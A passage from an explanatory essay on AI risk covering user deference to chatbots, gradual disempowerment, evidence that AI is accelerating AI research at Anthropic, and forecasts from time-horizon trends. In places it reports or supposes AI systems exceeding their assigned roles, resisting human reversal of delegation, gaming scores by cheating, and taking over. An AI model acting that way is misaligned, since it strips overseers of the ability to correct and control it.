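*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) measured people's performance on logic puzzles in rounds before, during and after AI help was available. In the last round, those who had asked for help solved 3.42 items a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. The experimenters randomly varied the cost of the help, but participants chose whether to ask for it, so people who were worse at the puzzles may have asked more often. The experiment also measured only short-term learning on one kind of task.

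Nobody can yet extend such results to whole populations. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), randomised studies reliably find that people perform better while AI is helping them. But the studies that can isolate an effect on skill are small and each specific to one setting, and the large datasets do not record skill.

The largest study of deference concerns personal advice. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automated tool to search 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, for those that might lead users to believe something false, adopt value judgements not their own, or act against their values. Severe cases of the most common kind, distorted beliefs, made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In some other conversations, users asked for word-for-word romantic messages over 50 to 100 exchanges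 and appeared to send them almost unchanged. A few users later regretted messages that Claude had drafted, saying things such as "it wasn't me".

In a separate set of conversations that users rated, moderate or severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, and the kinds of people who send ratings may have changed. Users also rated these cases more favorably than average, so companies that train AI to please users in the short term may be encouraging deference.

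The study mostly measures the potential for harm, because a transcript rarely shows what the user did next. It also distinguishes deference from disempowerment, since someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation is no less able to act on their values. Two of the four researchers also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, and they describe that paper's scenario as more permanent and structural than anything they measured. Bad advice about a relationship, for example, doesn't reduce a citizen's influence over the government.

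Decisions inside institutions bear more directly on the thesis, but there is less evidence about them. Bollinger and colleagues recommend watching first for an AI system that an institution has properly deployed and that gradually goes beyond its assigned role, because AI already has the abilities this requires. They suggest looking for signs in budgets, purchasing records and regulatory filings. Their evidence is mostly the judgement of 14 practitioners, and they had no confirmed cases to test their methods on.

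### Whether people could take the work back

Shareholders would still own the automated companies and citizens would still vote, but these formal powers might not let people reverse course. Christiano wrote in 2019 that investors might keep their shares while their advisers manipulated them into thinking they had an effect on the world. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also separates formal authority from real influence, but it counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence and every realistic means of restoring it, so dependence on AI isn't enough by itself.

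By that standard, legal authority matters a great deal while orders still have an effect. A parliament has not lost control if it can make banks retrain their analysts and officials can check that they have done so. The owners of the imaginary bank are worse off in the fifth year, because they can order the staff to take over but the staff will not be able to comply for three years.

In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano imagined people delegating work to 100 billion AI workers. He thought people would eventually be unable to reverse this, because they would have no other way to get the work done and because the AI workers could stop them. The first reason fits the passive route, but the second belongs to active loss of control because it depends on AI systems resisting.

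AI might also strengthen human judgement. A voter could ask a trustworthy AI adviser what a bill would do, and a minister could ask one to look for flaws in a plan. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that aligning individual AI systems would be enough, because competition would still push people out. If every company had an honest adviser, each adviser might correctly tell its company to automate before its rivals did. But honest advisers could also help rivals find and enforce limits that would leave them all better off. It may be harder to get people to choose such advisers, since users approved of the conversations that Sharma and colleagues flagged.

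People have also delegated to markets and bureaucracies for centuries and survived. Christiano accepts that, in the short term, the forces taking control from people would look much like corporate lobbying. But markets and bureaucracies have always needed people, and a clerk can leak a document or soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. These checks would disappear only if AI replaced nearly all the clerks and soldiers, and most firms that use AI still use it for only a few functions. This history is therefore a good reason to doubt that disempowerment is close, but it is a poor guide to what would happen in a fully automated society.

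Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues leave out resistance. He says their scenario contains only feedback that makes the problem worse, with society sliding towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition". He expects people to organise for and against AI, and countries to adopt it at different speeds. How people react will depend on what they believe AI is doing to them, just as a rumour can cause a run on a healthy bank.

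Christiano and Critch both considered resistance and expected it to fail. In Christiano's account, countries that slow down fall behind economically and militarily. In one of Critch's stories, governments could shut down the production web only by fighting a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them. Both assume that competition will prove stronger than politics, but the retreat from nuclear power in some countries shows that it isn't always. Jedlička thinks the mere expectation of superintelligence could cause a sudden social upheaval before it arrives, but he doesn't promise that resistance would succeed. His objection is therefore stronger against the idea that disempowerment would be gradual than against the idea that it could happen.

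### Losing control to AI or to other people

In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* reports that he also criticised the industry for lazily assuming that superintelligence is inevitable and that safety is the only problem left. He wanted AI to give everyone more agency, and thought this would probably require the whole industry to leave its "default path".

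Wang's statement is weak evidence for gradual disempowerment. He worried mainly about self-improving AI and research too fast for people to understand, and in the reported parts of his essay he didn't explain how institutions might stop needing people. Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* notes that he did not say whether Meta was on the default path. In a separate post, he pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model for months and that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wanted AI companies to use most of their computing power to serve customers instead of for self-improvement. That policy might slow an intelligence explosion, but it would also give customers more AI to delegate to.

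Some critics think the danger comes from people. Common Dreams reports that Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, a physicist at the University of New Hampshire, said that no superintelligence is coming and that the risk is "the technofascists". In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one anonymous participant imagined people delegating key decisions to tools owned by the top two AI companies. People would lose some of their ability to think critically and the companies' owners would gain influence, so gradual disempowerment would mainly be a form of inequality.

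The two cases differ in whether the owners could still change course. If the owners of two companies could stop but choose not to, other people have lost control to them. But if any owner who slowed down would go bankrupt, and the owners could not agree to slow down together, they have lost control too. Kulveit and colleagues' thesis holds only in the second case.

One situation could also lead to the other. In the second year, the imaginary bank's owners benefit from lower costs while its analysts lose their careers. By the fifth year, the owners can't tell whether their own loans are sound. The people who could have reversed the change were profiting from it when reversing it would have been easiest.

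## How AI could speed up its own development

When an AI company hands its research to AI, it gets better AI, which can then take over more of the research. This loop is the third stage of the staged path and the exception Narayanan and Kapoor make to their view of AI as a normal technology. Until recently, outsiders had to rely almost entirely on the companies' own claims about how far it had gone. In autumn 2026, METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal records and concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI.

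### One turn of the loop

Much AI research is trial and error. A researcher thinks of a change, such as a new way to filter training data, writes code to test it on a small model, and studies the results. Most ideas fail. The company combines the successful ones in a large training run, which produces its next model. AI can help at every step, and if the new model is better at these steps than the old one, the next round of research goes faster.

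Suppose one test takes ten working days: one to find the idea, four to write and correct the code, three to run it on the company's chips, and two to interpret the results. An AI system that makes coding eight times as fast cuts the four days to half a day. The test then takes 6.5 days, so the researcher works about 1.5 times as fast. Even if AI did all the thinking and coding instantly, the three days on the chips would remain, so the researcher could work at most about 3.3 times as fast. To get past that limit, the researcher would have to choose better tests or run more of them at once, which takes more chips.

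AI has gone furthest in coding. Tom's Hardware reports that, according to Anthropic, Claude writes more than 80% of the code the company adds to its own software. On the hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic also asks each new model to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview, then unreleased, made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Nobody outside the company audited these figures, and Anthropic published them days after filing to go public.

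Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each produced eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had a few years earlier. The company calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because line counts measure quantity and not quality.

A later Anthropic index is meant to measure research as a whole. In a September 2026 post, the company estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. A biased rater could easily get the estimated share wrong, but bias is less likely to explain so large a rise, provided that the same rater judged both months.

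### From more code to faster progress

Code output, research output and the pace of progress do not necessarily rise in proportion. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, defines a fourfold speed-up for researchers as one where a company would be equally happy with its present AI tools or with no AI and staff who did four hours' work in every hour. That work includes meetings, reading and thinking as well as coding. Anthropic's staff had reported gains of about this size from Mythos Preview, but Greenblatt thought they were very unlikely to be right.

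In July 2026 Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own opinion, calculated how much faster researchers would work if they produced eight times as much code. He assumed that they used to spend half their time coding and that AI helped with nothing else. A standard economic formula then gives a speed-up of 8 to the power of one half, or 2.83. The result hardly changes if code is a somewhat better or worse substitute for other work. It would change if every test needed a fixed amount of code, as in the ten-day example, but then code output could only have doubled. Since it rose eightfold, Anthropic's researchers must be finding uses for the extra code.

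Some of those uses may be worth little. Kwa's colleagues, for example, had AI build a diagram of how all the tasks in a project depended on one another, which nobody would have programmed by hand. AI may also write longer code for the same job. In an earlier METR trial, it was an estimated 1.8 times as long, though with a wide margin of error. Correcting for this alone would reduce the researcher's speed-up to roughly 2. Kwa's central guess was 2.5.

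The company speeds up by less than its researchers do, because research also needs computing power, or compute. Kwa uses a rough formula from Greenblatt:

speed of research = (researchers' speed-up)^0.55 × (growth in compute)^0.45.

If compute stays the same, researchers who work 2.83 times as fast make research 1.77 times as fast, and they would have to work about 3.5 times as fast to double the speed of research. Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, written soon after Anthropic announced Mythos, was more cautious. Todd took Greenblatt's estimate that AI made researchers 1.6 times as productive and concluded that overall progress would be only about 1.2 times as fast. Greenblatt, Kwa and Todd made these estimates before METR published its findings.

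### When the loop accelerates

Faster research is not yet an intelligence explosion. For that, each improvement must make the next one come sooner. A simple growth model shows what this requires. Let A be the level of AI software, meaning how much ability developers get from a given amount of compute, and let R be research effort. Then

growth rate of A is proportional to R^λ × A^(−β).

The exponent λ measures how much extra effort speeds up progress. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the speed. It is lower if the extra workers duplicate one another's work or queue for the same chips. The exponent β measures how much harder improvements become to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

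As long as people do the research, the amount of research, R, grows only as fast as companies can hire. If AI does the research on a fixed number of chips, doubling the quality of the software, A, doubles the research, so R is proportional to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so growth accelerates if λ is greater than β and slows if λ is smaller.

If β is 0.6, doubling A makes further improvements 2^0.6, or 1.52, times as hard to find. If λ is 1, the doubling also makes research twice as fast, so if the first doubling took four months, the next takes less. If λ is 0.5, research becomes only 1.41 times as fast, and the next doubling takes about 7% longer than the first.

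| Doubling of A | Months needed if λ = 1 | Months needed if λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Second | 3.0 | 4.3 |
| Third | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| Fourth | 1.7 | 4.9 |
| Tenth | 0.3 | 7.5 |
| First ten together | 15.5 | 55.7 |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as good. This takes 15.5 months with the higher λ and more than four and a half years with the lower one. In the accelerating case, infinitely many doublings would take only about 16.5 months, after which A would be infinite. That can't happen, so something must slow the doublings first, such as a shortage of chips or data, a physical limit or a decision to stop. We can't tell from the model which of these will come first or how good the software will be by then.

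It also assumes that AI does all the research. If people still do part of it, doubling A may raise research effort by only half. Even with a λ of 1, research would then go 1.5 times as fast while improvements became 1.52 times as hard to find, so growth would hold roughly steady. AI can therefore make research much faster without starting a self-sustaining loop. Tom Cunningham and colleagues have argued that the feedback from AI to AI research is not yet self-sustaining, and that could be true even at a company whose progress has doubled.

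### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on real progress comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR's staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October to find out whether the company's progress had accelerated, how much of the acceleration AI had caused, and whether anything was likely to stop it.

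Anthropic gave METR a great deal of confidential material. The list quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* includes test scores for unreleased models, past gains in training efficiency, the compute used in each area, staff numbers, spending on AI agents, and internal documents about research that AI had done by itself. METR also held about 15 interviews with important staff, though these excluded the most sensitive topics. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld data METR had asked for.

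METR's main public measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The research group Epoch AI combines the results of 37 benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single ECI score. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's version gives more weight to coding and to work by agents. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

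Anthropic's technical report on its Haiku 5.5 model had given a figure of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released. Three of these finished training between July and October. People who study only the models on sale may therefore notice an acceleration months late.

METR's overall judgement is less precise than the figure of 1.9. Most of the staff who worked on the assessment think that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but only on well-specified tasks. They would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3, and they still disagree.

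One estimate puts AI's share of the current acceleration at about 80%. If the pace has doubled, AI has added 80% of the old pace and other causes have added 20%. METR is confident that Anthropic did not speed up by expanding its training compute faster than before. But it calls the 80% figure very uncertain, and thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

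Anthropic's staff reported much larger effects. In informal Slack polls, users of the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported from Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and one person's gain is not the same as a gain for the company. In May, METR (2026) had found the staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report too small and too coarse to show much about risk. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the chance of a large acceleration before AI could do all the research.

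### Evidence that the public cannot see

Anthropic had the right to remove any confidential information from the assessment. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic cut most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose which of them depended on the missing material, but it acknowledges that the public must trust its judgement more than is ideal. Even people who saw the evidence found it hard to interpret, since much of it had several plausible readings.

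Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check, but argued that describing exactly what drives the acceleration would show other developers how to go faster and so add to the risks that worry METR. He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised a report with Anthropic's analysis of its own speed.

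His argument would justify leaving out technical methods, but a company about to sell shares also has commercial reasons for secrecy, as McCandlish acknowledged. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the missing evidence was withheld for each reason. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that METR takes donations and does not accept payment for its assessments, although AI companies give it free access to their models.

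An earlier episode shows why outside access matters. In its public risk report of August, Anthropic said that the speedup in research from AI was well above zero but less than a doubling. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less definite. It gave a central estimate just below 2x and called a speedup above 2x plausible, although Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97x from one of the company's leading indicators and concluded that the public version understated the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

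METR lists reasons its estimate might be wrong in either direction. The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on messier work. Anthropic may also have improved unusually slowly from 2023 to 2025, which would make almost any later pace look fast. On the other hand, some growth rates seem to have risen again recently, and the index has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' practical effects.

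### What a doubling implies for researchers

If a company speeds up less than its researchers do, a doubling of the company's pace implies a much larger change in their work. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra estimates the size of that change by working backwards in three steps. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the uncut version.

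As in *AI 2027*, better software supplies only part of overall progress, so if training compute grows no faster than before, software must improve more than twice as fast to double the overall rate. Cotra estimates that it must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast, which is right if software previously supplied between half and two-thirds of all progress. If its share was half, for example, software improving three times as fast would contribute 1.5 times the old overall rate and compute would still contribute 0.5, for a total of 2. She then widens the range to between 2 and 3 because both the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

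Finding better software takes both labour and compute for experiments. If both matter equally and the compute doesn't change, labour must grow by the square of the software speed-up, a factor of 4 to 9. Faster research also uses up easy ideas sooner, so maintaining the new pace takes more and more labour. Cotra thinks that after several months of this, each researcher may be working about ten times as fast. She compares it to living through ten days for every day that passes outside.

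Kwa calculated that speeding up researchers by a factor of 3.5 would double the pace of progress. His figure is lower than Cotra's mainly because he applied Greenblatt's formula directly to the company's overall pace, while Cotra first removed the part of progress that comes from growth in training compute.

Cotra notes that her estimate is surprisingly close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff reported, but her method magnifies any error in METR's figure, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. METR would not be surprised by a company pace of either 1.3 or 3 times the old one. If software supplied half of past progress and AI caused the whole acceleration, the slower pace would imply a researcher speed-up of only about 2.6, and the faster one would imply 25.

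### Catching up or compounding

The acceleration may also have a more ordinary cause. In 2024, companies began training models to reason at length before answering, by rewarding correct solutions. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, responded to METR's findings by comparing Anthropic with OpenAI. OpenAI's scores on Epoch's index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and because OpenAI then led the field, the whole industry seemed to accelerate. Anthropic's scores did not begin to rise about twice as fast until late 2025.

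Progress at OpenAI and Anthropic has doubled in speed once each, at different times. If AI agents were now doubling progress on top of the gain from reasoning, the leading models would be improving about four times as fast as before 2024, which they are not. Nobody attributed OpenAI's doubling to coding agents, which were too weak in 2024, so nostalgebraist sees no reason to attribute Anthropic's to them. Anthropic may have benefited from large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI did.

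Epoch AI tested several curves against four measures of AI ability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. Two straight lines fit those three best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with reasoning models improving roughly two to three times as fast. This looks more like a change of method than a loop in which AI keeps speeding up its own development.

METR agrees with part of the objection, that other causes mattered in late 2025, but disagrees about why the pace remains high a year later. Cotra reports that Anthropic removed METR's reasons for attributing this mostly to AI, so outsiders can't weigh them against nostalgebraist's argument. Anthropic's next few models should help settle the question. A single delayed gain would keep the company on its new straight line, whereas a self-reinforcing loop with no bottleneck would make the line curve upwards. METR's estimate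 rose from 1.7 to 1.9 when it included unreleased models, which fits a loop, but the rise is too small to show one because 1.7 lies well inside METR's confidence interval.

Todd had raised similar doubts about Mythos Preview in the spring. On Anthropic's index, the model represented about six months of progress in two months. He thought the most likely explanations were chance and an unusually large increase in training compute, which the company could not keep repeating. METR has since weakened the second explanation, at least for the year as a whole. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had also expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

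### What AI could not yet do alone

Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI speeds up their work mainly by assisting them rather than by contributing on its own. METR saw signs, however, that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. According to McCandlish, METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself. Anthropic had similarly said in April that the acceleration was concentrated in "engineering execution rather than research judgment".

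In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI claimed that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and choose the priorities. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. A system that needs frequent correction can still save time, but the need for supervision limits how many such systems one researcher can use.

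Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested AI's judgement more directly in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 unpublished research questions from two papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Another run on one of the papers, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, ended similarly. Two cases are too few to establish a success rate, and the study came out in July, before METR's assessment and before the newest internal models had finished training. Still, the results fit the description by Anthropic's staff of AI as much better at carrying out research than at deciding what the research has shown.

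This matters for the growth model because judgement limits how far R can rise with A. When coding is slow, a poor choice of experiment wastes some days of programming. As coding comes to take almost no time, choosing and interpreting experiments becomes most of the job, and a company can use more AI labour only as fast as people can direct it. If AI's judgement improves as its coding has, that limit will disappear.

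### Whether chips will hold the loop back

AI that does all the thinking will still need chips to run its experiments. In Greenblatt's formula, this need slows research, so ten times as much labour with the same compute makes research only 3.5 times as fast, and a hundred times as much makes it only 12.6 times as fast. The extra labour makes up for scarce chips through smaller or better-chosen experiments.

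A sceptic can keep the same weights and assume that labour is a worse substitute for chips. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, ten times the labour makes research only twice as fast, and unlimited labour makes it at most 2.2 times as fast. Demirer and colleagues' figure for software was even lower, at 0.25, but it was for substitution between AI's code and human work, not between labour and chips.

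METR saw no evidence that chips, data or a lack of new ideas would seriously hold back progress at Anthropic in the next 12 months, or that returns were diminishing strongly. It has little confidence in this conclusion, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more information, and Anthropic removed the detailed analysis. Cotra's figures allow a rough check of the sceptic's limit of 2.2 times the old rate of software progress. If AI alone has raised that rate to 2.5 to 3 times what it was, it has already passed the limit. But if Anthropic's overall pace is only 1.3 times what it was, software progress need only have sped up to about 1.6 times the old rate, and the limit could still be right.

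The published exponents for labour can also be used in the growth model. With compute fixed, λ is 0.55 using Greenblatt's exponent and 0.5 under Cotra's assumption of equal importance. Growth then accelerates only if β is below about 0.5. With the example's β of 0.6, growth would slow by about 3.5% per doubling with Greenblatt's exponent and 7% with Cotra's. Neither exponent is an estimate of β. METR did not find strongly diminishing returns, which suggests that β is not very high, but one year at one company is a short record to judge from.

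Compute is also growing. Kwa estimates that it grows about threefold a year, which by itself multiplies research input by about 1.6 each year. If compute grew eightfold in two years while researchers came to work 3.5 times as fast, AI research would go about five times as fast. Some of that increase would only offset the growing difficulty of finding improvements, as growth in compute always has. But AI companies could keep accelerating for as long as they can buy chips, even if software alone would not sustain the loop. This gives governments and chip makers some influence over how fast the loop runs.

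### Whether AI research is easy to score

In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, Ramez Naam (2026) argues that the loop is too weak to produce an explosion, and he reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. He wrote in September, before METR published its findings. A doubling at Anthropic weakens his case if AI caused most of it, because most outsiders expected a much smaller effect. But his distinction between a useful loop and an explosive one still holds, since with a λ of 0.5 in the model, software keeps improving indefinitely without exploding.

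The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel expects an explosion. On 24 November, after METR's report, he answered objections from his readers and listeners in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). One of them, Jim, asked whether Patel had a real job that involved using AI every day, since Jim did and saw nothing like the predicted change. Patel largely accepts Jim's observation. He has long argued that AI is less useful because it is weak at learning on the job, and he thinks it is still worse than people at almost everything. But he says AI research is unusual because, like mathematics, it produces many results that a computer can check. A system could therefore become excellent at AI research while remaining a poor office worker, and then help build a successor that was good at both.

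That reply explains how Jim and METR could both be right. If it is correct, a great deal depends on how well a computer can score AI research. Another critic, Cindy Wu, objected that defining the score is most of the work. Researchers have to turn a vague aim such as good judgement into something a model can practise, without letting the model raise its score by cheating. Each measure needs data and realistic tasks, and someone has to fix it when a model finds a loophole.

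Patel answers that good measures already exist. In pre-training, when a model learns from a vast body of text, developers measure how well it predicts text it has not seen. They could also measure how fast a model masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether one trained only on writing from before 1700 could work out general relativity. He adds that improvements found on one task often help with others. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, for translation. They first developed reasoning training on school mathematics and simple coding.

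These examples show that improving a narrow score can lead to broad gains, though people chose which inventions to pursue beyond the original task. Such scores also don't measure everything developers want from a model. A model that predicts text better may still fail to recognise its own mistakes or act honestly when nobody can check. METR's figure is limited in the same way, since it applies to well-specified tasks. If AI speeds up research most where scores are easiest to compute, abilities could advance faster than methods for judging whether the resulting systems are aligned.

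Wu also doubted that AI could supply the data. Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in pre-training than better designs did. Most of the improvement in data came from better filtering and from creating artificial text. Machine-learning researchers do this without doctors or lawyers, so Patel expects AI that can do these researchers' work to improve the data too. But their study concerns pre-training, and developers may still need specialists, such as surgeons or judges, to design realistic tasks for later stages and say what good work looks like in difficult cases. Collecting enough of these judgements could take longer than writing the code that uses them.

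## Forecasts of when the thresholds will be crossed

The speed of the research loop largely determines how soon AI could reach the last stages of the path, and well-informed people give very different dates. In November 2026, one researcher gave a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year, while another expected AI to take until about 2040 to automate all work. Part of that gap is a real disagreement about AI, but a surprising amount of the wider spread of forecasts comes from people forecasting different events.

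### Which event a forecast dates

Forecasts usually concern one of five milestones:

- an automated coder, which can take over the coding work of an AI company
- fully automated AI research, including the choice and interpretation of experiments
- general AI, which matches people across most mental work, by definitions that vary a lot
- superintelligence
- takeover, or the loss of control in some other form

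*AI 2027* gives a date for each threshold. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, AI passes the human level in mid-2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028. The first openly hostile act comes in mid-2030. These dates mark different events, so someone who quotes "2027" from the scenario may agree completely with someone who quotes "2030".

The word "superintelligence" can refer to two different thresholds. Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* uses it both for AI that can fully automate AI research and for AI that can do every digital task, and the second could arrive well after the first.

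Forecasters also differ in what they assume and which statistic they report. Some assume that nobody will slow AI development down, while others allow for regulation, war or a market crash. The most likely year can come well before the median, the date by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance the event will have happened. If someone gives 2027 a 15% chance and every later year a little less, 2027 is their most likely year, even though they think the event will probably come later.

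### Extending METR's trend

Many forecasts of the first milestone start from METR's chart of time horizons. An AI model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and their co-authors (2025) introduced the measure in a METR paper. They timed people with relevant expertise on software and research tasks, gave the same tasks to AI models, and fitted a curve to show how each model's success rate fell as the tasks got longer. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its curve crosses 50%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet it was about 50 minutes, and the best models' horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

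METR (2026) explains that an AI with a 12-hour horizon succeeds half the time at tasks that take a person 12 hours, and that when it succeeds, it is usually much faster than the person. The name misleads many readers into thinking that the AI can work alone for 12 hours.

To extend the trend, a forecaster needs only a starting point, a target and a doubling time:

months needed = doubling time × log₂(target horizon ÷ present horizon).

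METR evaluated Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and estimated its time horizon at 16 hours or more. A working month is about 167 hours, 10.4 times as long, so the horizon would have to double about 3.4 times from 16 hours to reach a month.

| Doubling time | Period it comes from | Time from 16 to 167 hours | Date, counting from March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | METR's January 2026 estimate for models since 2024 | about 10 months | January 2027 |
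| 4 months | Several later estimates of the recent pace | about 13.5 months | spring 2027 |
| 7 months | METR's original trend, 2019 to 2025 | about 24 months | March 2028 |

An earlier essay, *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, also used the four-month rate and projected a time horizon of one working month at the end of 2027. It called its own extrapolation to 2030 irresponsible. Starting from Mythos Preview moves the working-month date more than half a year earlier, so models have improved faster than the essay projected.

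METR published its newest chart on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now do tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this task length doubles every 3.6 months. At that pace, it would double twice, from 40 hours to a working month of 160 hours, in a little over seven months.

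### Why the line may mislead

The starting point is about as uncertain as the rate. METR warned in May 2026 that its tests could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, because the best models were solving some of the hardest tasks and had few left to fail. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. At four months per doubling, models would reach a horizon of one working month in about five months if they started from 66 hours, and in 20 months if they started from 5.

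Human completion times for the long tasks are also mostly estimates. In its January revision, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. It added that the trend was somewhat sensitive to the choice of tasks. The November version includes much longer tasks, which models are more likely to fail, but few organisations can afford to pay experts for weeks to check how long such tasks take.

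A 50% success rate is a low bar for most work. At 80%, Mythos Preview's horizon was only about four hours, so at four months per doubling it would take 21 or 22 months to reach a working month, eight months longer than at 50%. One commenter on *METR Time Horizons* pointed out that Opus 4.6, whose 50% score had caused excitement, was close to the existing straight trend line at 80%. Some of the apparent jump may therefore have been noise.

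The tasks are also less messy than real work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, lists several differences that METR itself acknowledges: a computer can score every task, no task involves other agents, and mistakes carry a penalty in very few. He also objects that METR took its human times from a small and biased sample. The chart is still informative because coding matters first on the staged path, so Witkin goes too far in concluding that it offers almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace much human work. But the limits are evident when METR tests judgement. When it asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

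Google and OpenAI have published AI success rates on their own staff's work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates from these rates that AI's 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, is only about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Horizons projected from benchmarks are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. If the gap stayed at 33-fold, it would delay the forecast by about five doublings of the horizon, or 20 months at four months per doubling. Naam thinks the delay will be longer, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the projected horizon did.

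OpenAI's figures look different at lower success rates. The November edition of *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October, agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Doubling task length therefore lowers the success rate by about 10 or 11 percentage points, and agents gained 22 or 23 points in seven months. This means the length of task they could complete at a given success rate doubled roughly twice, or once every three and a half months, about the same pace as on METR's chart.

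This calculation is rough because it rests on four estimates, and the mix of tasks that researchers give to agents may have changed. Still, the calculation suggests that METR's chart overstates the length of the tasks AI can do in real research more than it overstates how fast that length is growing. Naam's slower growth at 80% matters most where people cannot easily check the result. For example, an AI company can't repeat a decision about which line of research to fund for a year the way it can repeat an experiment.

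*METR Time Horizons* predicted that progress would return to the slower, seven-month pace in 2026 or 2027. Companies had recently begun to use far more computing power for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, and they could not keep multiplying that amount for long. If The Information's figure of 3.6 months is right, the slowdown had not begun by November.

### The AI Futures Project's model

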